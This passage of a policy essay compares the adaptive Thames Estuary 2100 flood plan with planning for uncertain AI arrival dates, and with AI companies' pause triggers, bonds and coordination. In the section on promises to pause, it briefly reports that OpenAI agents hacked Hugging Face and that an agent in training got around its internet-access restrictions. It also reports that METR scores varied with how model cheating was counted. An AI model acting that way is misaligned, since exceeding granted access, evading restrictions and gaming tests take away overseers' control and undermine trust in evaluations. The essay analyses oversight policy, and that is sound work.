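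The table shows how the first full review changed the plan, and mostly follows the list in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Original plan | Updated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
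| Have that option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea had risen about as fast as the original plan assumed, which gave no reason to change the barrier's 2070 date. But more frequent closures suggested that the upstream defences would need raising sooner. Separately, the agency brought forward the choice of a new barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval. Planners who monitored only the sea level would have missed both problems.

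The agency still needs forecasts. For its review, it used the highest rate of sea-level rise in the UK's 2018 climate projections, and a lower rate would have given later dates. But a forecast error does less damage than it would in a fixed plan, because the agency can correct a date several times before anyone starts building.

Keeping several options open also makes a plan less dependent on one forecast. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the end of the century, four of which have similar costs and benefits. Until it chooses, the agency wants the right to use land for all of them, although land along the estuary is in great demand. One option, which would let floodwater into four storage areas, would work only if flood forecasts became more reliable.

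So far the plan has changed dates, and most of the construction has yet to happen. This is good evidence that monitoring can change a long-range plan, but much weaker evidence that people will build the defences on time. The reviews can also run late. In 2021 the Environment Agency expected the next one in 2025, and its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) web page shows that it added a summary of that review in August 2026.

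### Preparing for AI to arrive early or late

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people planning for advanced AI should stop trying to decide whether it will come early or late, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

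Ord uses one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts to show the danger of planning for a single date. It gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Under that forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period. Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them just because the evidence can't rule it out. He doesn't think they can wait for the answer, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the changes are already happening.

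Ord's solution is to spread the work across early and late arrival dates. Some people should prepare for AI that arrives soon, when the world is least ready for it. Others should start projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He thinks that governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may do too little for a late one. People preparing for a late arrival also have to consider that by then other companies may lead the field and today's political contacts may have lost power.

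Ord gives the example of a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives before then at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. That figure is a little high, because a book's influence doesn't all come in year five. If the influence built up evenly between year 5 and Ord's median arrival date in year 12, and the probability of arrival rose evenly over the same years, the book would keep about 65% of its value. Ord also discounts slow projects because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so a person's work may count for more today. Even so, someone whose slow project is twice as valuable as her best quick one has good reason to stick with it.

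Sarma and colleagues reach similar conclusions for governments. They compare AI forecasts to the scenarios used by military planners, who can prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on its odds. They separate investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives from policies that make sense only if it arrives at a particular time. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense if it arrives late.

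They also recommend timing each policy by the evidence most relevant to it. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages, but governments have to set up the retraining and insurance schemes years in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

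The comparison with military planning is useful, but it makes the choice look too easy. Money spent on one scenario isn't available for another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of being unprepared can be used to justify almost any expense. They also admit that many of their proposed preparations won't be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right.

### Whether a robust plan exists

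The physicist who criticised the *AI 2027* model and drew six different curves through its data advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could backfire if their expectations turn out to be badly wrong. One of the forecasters largely agreed, but found the advice hard to follow without at least a rough idea of how likely the various possibilities are.

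A writer who works on AI governance objected more strongly. Someone who refuses to act on a bad model still acts on another, usually unstated, model that favors staying in the same job and carrying on as before. Most people have hardly reacted to AI, so the writer found it odd to direct the warning at the few who had. Those few had mostly changed careers, saved more, or put off buying a house, starting a doctorate or having children. The writer considered these reasonable hedges that wouldn't do lasting damage if AI came late. That is true of extra savings, but people who put off having children may find later that they can't have them.

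The writer also argued that a robust plan may not exist, at least in AI governance. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might go into state-level policy or work with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A person who tries to do both may do neither well. In that case, she would do better to choose one, and even rough evidence about which arrival date is more likely, or where her work would achieve more, would help her decide.

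This objection to robust plans is stronger for a person than for a large group. A person can't easily pursue two careers, but a group can divide its members between them. Whether a group should do so depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. Suppose that 100 people can prepare for an early or a late arrival, the chance of an early one is 60%, and preparing for the wrong date achieves nothing. The table compares a case in which each extra person adds as much as the last with one in which the benefit grows only with the square root of the number of people. In both cases, 100 people preparing for the right date produce a benefit of 10.

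| People preparing for early and late arrival | Average benefit if each person adds the same | Average benefit if extra people add less |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 69 and 31 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 50 and 50 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 0 and 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If each additional person contributes as much as the last, everyone should prepare for the likelier date. The writer thought AI governance was close to this situation because so few people worked on it. If additional people contribute less and less, it is better to divide the group between the dates. The exact division hardly matters, so the group can do well with a very rough forecast.

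Some evidence could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could list the plans people are considering, estimate what each would achieve if AI arrived early or late, and see whether any does acceptably in both cases. Funders could check whether their tenth grant for one kind of work achieves about as much as their first. Knowing how fast people can switch between kinds of work would also help, because an expert on long-term policy who can move to urgent work within a few months gives up little by preparing for a late arrival. People who changed their lives because of *AI 2027* and now expect later dates can report what they lost by making those changes. Until someone collects such evidence, the critic's advice is easiest to apply to steps that are useful whenever AI arrives, and the writer's objection is most convincing for careers.

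### Promises to pause

Several AI companies have published safety policies with preset triggers, in the form of if-then commitments. If a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will add safeguards or hold the model back. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to stop when safeguards are missing. Events in 2026 tested how firm such commitments are.

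In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for this exception is that a pause by one company may let a less careful one move ahead. But the exception applies when competitors are close, which is also when each has the most reason to cut corners.

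OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

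OpenAI seems to have decided on these pauses in response to the incidents, without having promised them beforehand. Another company had promised to pause but withdrew that promise before acting on it. Two companies are too few to show that preset triggers are useless. But an actual break-in may be more persuasive than a test score, because nobody can argue that the threshold was in the wrong place. If a company waits for an incident before pausing, though, some of the harm will already have happened.

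OpenAI's policy also set a threshold in advance, and a model crossed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two days later, the company began releasing the model but restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold therefore changed how the company released the model but did not stop the release. That may have been the right response, but anyone who had assumed that "Critical" meant no release would have been wrong.

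In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow AI development if necessary, rather than for a slowdown itself. A government that builds such tools pays now for an option it may never use, as the Environment Agency does when it secures land for barriers it may never build. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary can still support building them if they are cheap enough and the government won't misuse them.

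### What makes a trigger work

A trigger should be something people can measure and can't easily dispute. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of 100 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, so people would have argued about whether a rule requiring action at 100 hours applied. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are observable in principle, but people could easily disagree about what "substantially" means.

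Sarma and colleagues themselves advise against treating such signs as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People also find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, because the right response depends on circumstances they can't foresee. Sarma and colleagues would instead use the signs to prompt a reassessment. This avoids committing a government to a response that no longer makes sense, but it also makes it easy to reassess and then do nothing.

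False alarms are another reason to be cautious about automatic responses. Suppose a real danger is present in one month out of a hundred, and a monthly test detects 90% of real dangers but also raises an alarm in 5% of the months without one. About five of every six alarms will then be false. If each alarm stops all training for a month, companies will soon press for a weaker rule. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. It may therefore be better to respond to the first alarm with something less disruptive, such as more testing, and to pause training only if the tests confirm the danger.

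The sign also has to appear early enough. If a danger begins at a certain level of ability, the trigger has to be set lower, so that people have time to respond while AI keeps improving. Suppose that the danger begins when AI reaches a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. With a lead time of *L* days and a doubling time of *d* days, the trigger should be at:

trigger level = 167 hours / 2^(*L*/*d*)

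The table gives the result for the slowest and fastest doubling times in METR's January estimates.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Trigger if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 years | 13 hours | 34 minutes |

If a government needs two years to respond, the right trigger depends heavily on the forecast, since the two trigger levels differ by a factor of 22. AI systems had already passed the lower one by early 2025. If the government needs only six months, the levels differ by a factor of about two. Preparation that shortens the response, such as drafting a law or agreeing in advance on how to verify a pause, therefore makes a plan less dependent on any one forecast. This is a good argument for the tools *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. A later trigger is harder to measure, however, because METR's tests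 in mid-2026 were unreliable above 16 hours.

Finally, someone must be obliged to act when the sign appears. Even on the Thames this is uncertain. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) quotes Julia King, who chaired the plan's advisory group, as saying that the Environment Agency is responsible for only 12% of the estuary's more than 3,000 flood defences. Other owners are responsible for the rest. The group later asked the government, in a letter published as UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, to give the plan legal force in planning decisions and to find long-term funding.

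Mengesha proposes a public register of AI contingency plans. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing the conditions that would trigger action, the steps they would take and the resources they would use. They could then see, before a crisis, how their plans fit together. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger conditions were met and it did nothing.

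The bond would have to be large. Suppose a pause would cost a company 300 but spare it 50 in damage to its own business. It would pause only if it stood to lose a bond of more than 250. If the authorities could prove a breach only half the time, the bond would have to be above 500. Pausing also costs more if competitors carry on, since they may take the company's customers, so a bond large enough for a shared pause may be too small for a company that has to pause alone.

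Companies could therefore promise to pause if their main rivals do the same. For this to work, they need to agree on the trigger and be able to check on one another. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could avoid a shared disaster only if they contributed enough money between them. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the danger and wanted to prevent it. Companies may find it easier to keep to a threshold they can all see, even if experts chose it somewhat arbitrarily, than to a more accurate one that is still disputed.
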